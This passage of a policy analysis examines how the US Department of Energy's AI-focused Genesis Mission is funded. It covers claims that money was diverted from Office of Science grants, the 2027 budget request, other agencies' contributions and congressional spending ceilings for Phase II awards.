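Worries about the budget began before the order. On 20 November 2025 DOE announced an Office of Fusion and an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Cho reported fears that DOE would create them from parts of its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. By April 2026 DOE had announced no plans to move Office of Science programmes into the new offices, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026).

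The administration's 2027 budget request gave researchers a stronger reason to worry by proposing to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, to $7.14 billion. Basic Energy Sciences, which supports fundamental research on catalysis, would lose 20%, and biological and environmental research would lose 54%. The request also included $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, mainly for three AI supercomputers. That money would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects, so it would not directly explain the research cuts.

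The more specific accusation is that DOE took money from ordinary grants to pay for Genesis. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the amount at nearly 10% of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget. This is weak evidence because it comes from the blog of a company that sells software for grant applicants, and the figure looks too high. Ten percent would be $840 million, almost three times the size of the call. Adding the $320 million from December brings the total to only about $614 million, or 7% of one year's budget, and part of that came from other sources.

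The underlying complaint has better support. IFP, a think tank, found that most of the money came from regular DOE appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. Some came from the 2025 budget law. The $293.76 million for the call also came from money DOE already had, although several other DOE offices ran the call with the Office of Science.

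In November, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His position is defensible if "diverting" means taking money away from science, because the awards pay for research on subjects DOE has long supported. Universities lead 60% of the July projects, and the catalysis project would have fitted an ordinary programme in Basic Energy Sciences.

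It is harder to defend on the question of whether other researchers lost opportunities, because without new appropriations, money spent on Genesis awards cannot also renew existing grants. The length of the awards matters too. A university group can plan a doctoral student's work around a three-year grant but not around a nine-month award, which ends long before the student finishes. DOE could largely settle the matter by publishing how much it spent on new and renewed grants in each field before and after Genesis began.

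### Other agencies and Congress

The same argument applies beyond DOE. In July, the White House brought more than 15 agencies into the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Kovac reported that the money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and others, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. At least part of the pledge therefore appears to be existing funding put to a new use.

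The administration had asked Congress to cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a science policy official under President Biden, welcomed DOE's call but worried about combining it with that cut. He argued that the two agencies do different jobs and that the NSF had funded much of the research that led to today's AI. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that stronger scientific leadership is hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public research spending.

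Gil himself told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that limited funding keeps the mission's impact smaller than it should be. Companies have committed $2.5 billion, but as computing time, access to models and similar help. This is valuable to a team short of computing power, but it does not pay for a chemist or a new reactor.

Both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices. If one in ten of the roughly 280 Phase I teams won an average Phase II award of $13 million, the new awards would cost about $120 million a year, on top of $73 million for the three-year projects already selected. The total is about 40% of the Senate's ceiling, which must also cover the mission's other work in those offices.

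DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December. The deadline for Phase II applications is six days later, so Phase I teams may have to apply before they know how much money is available.
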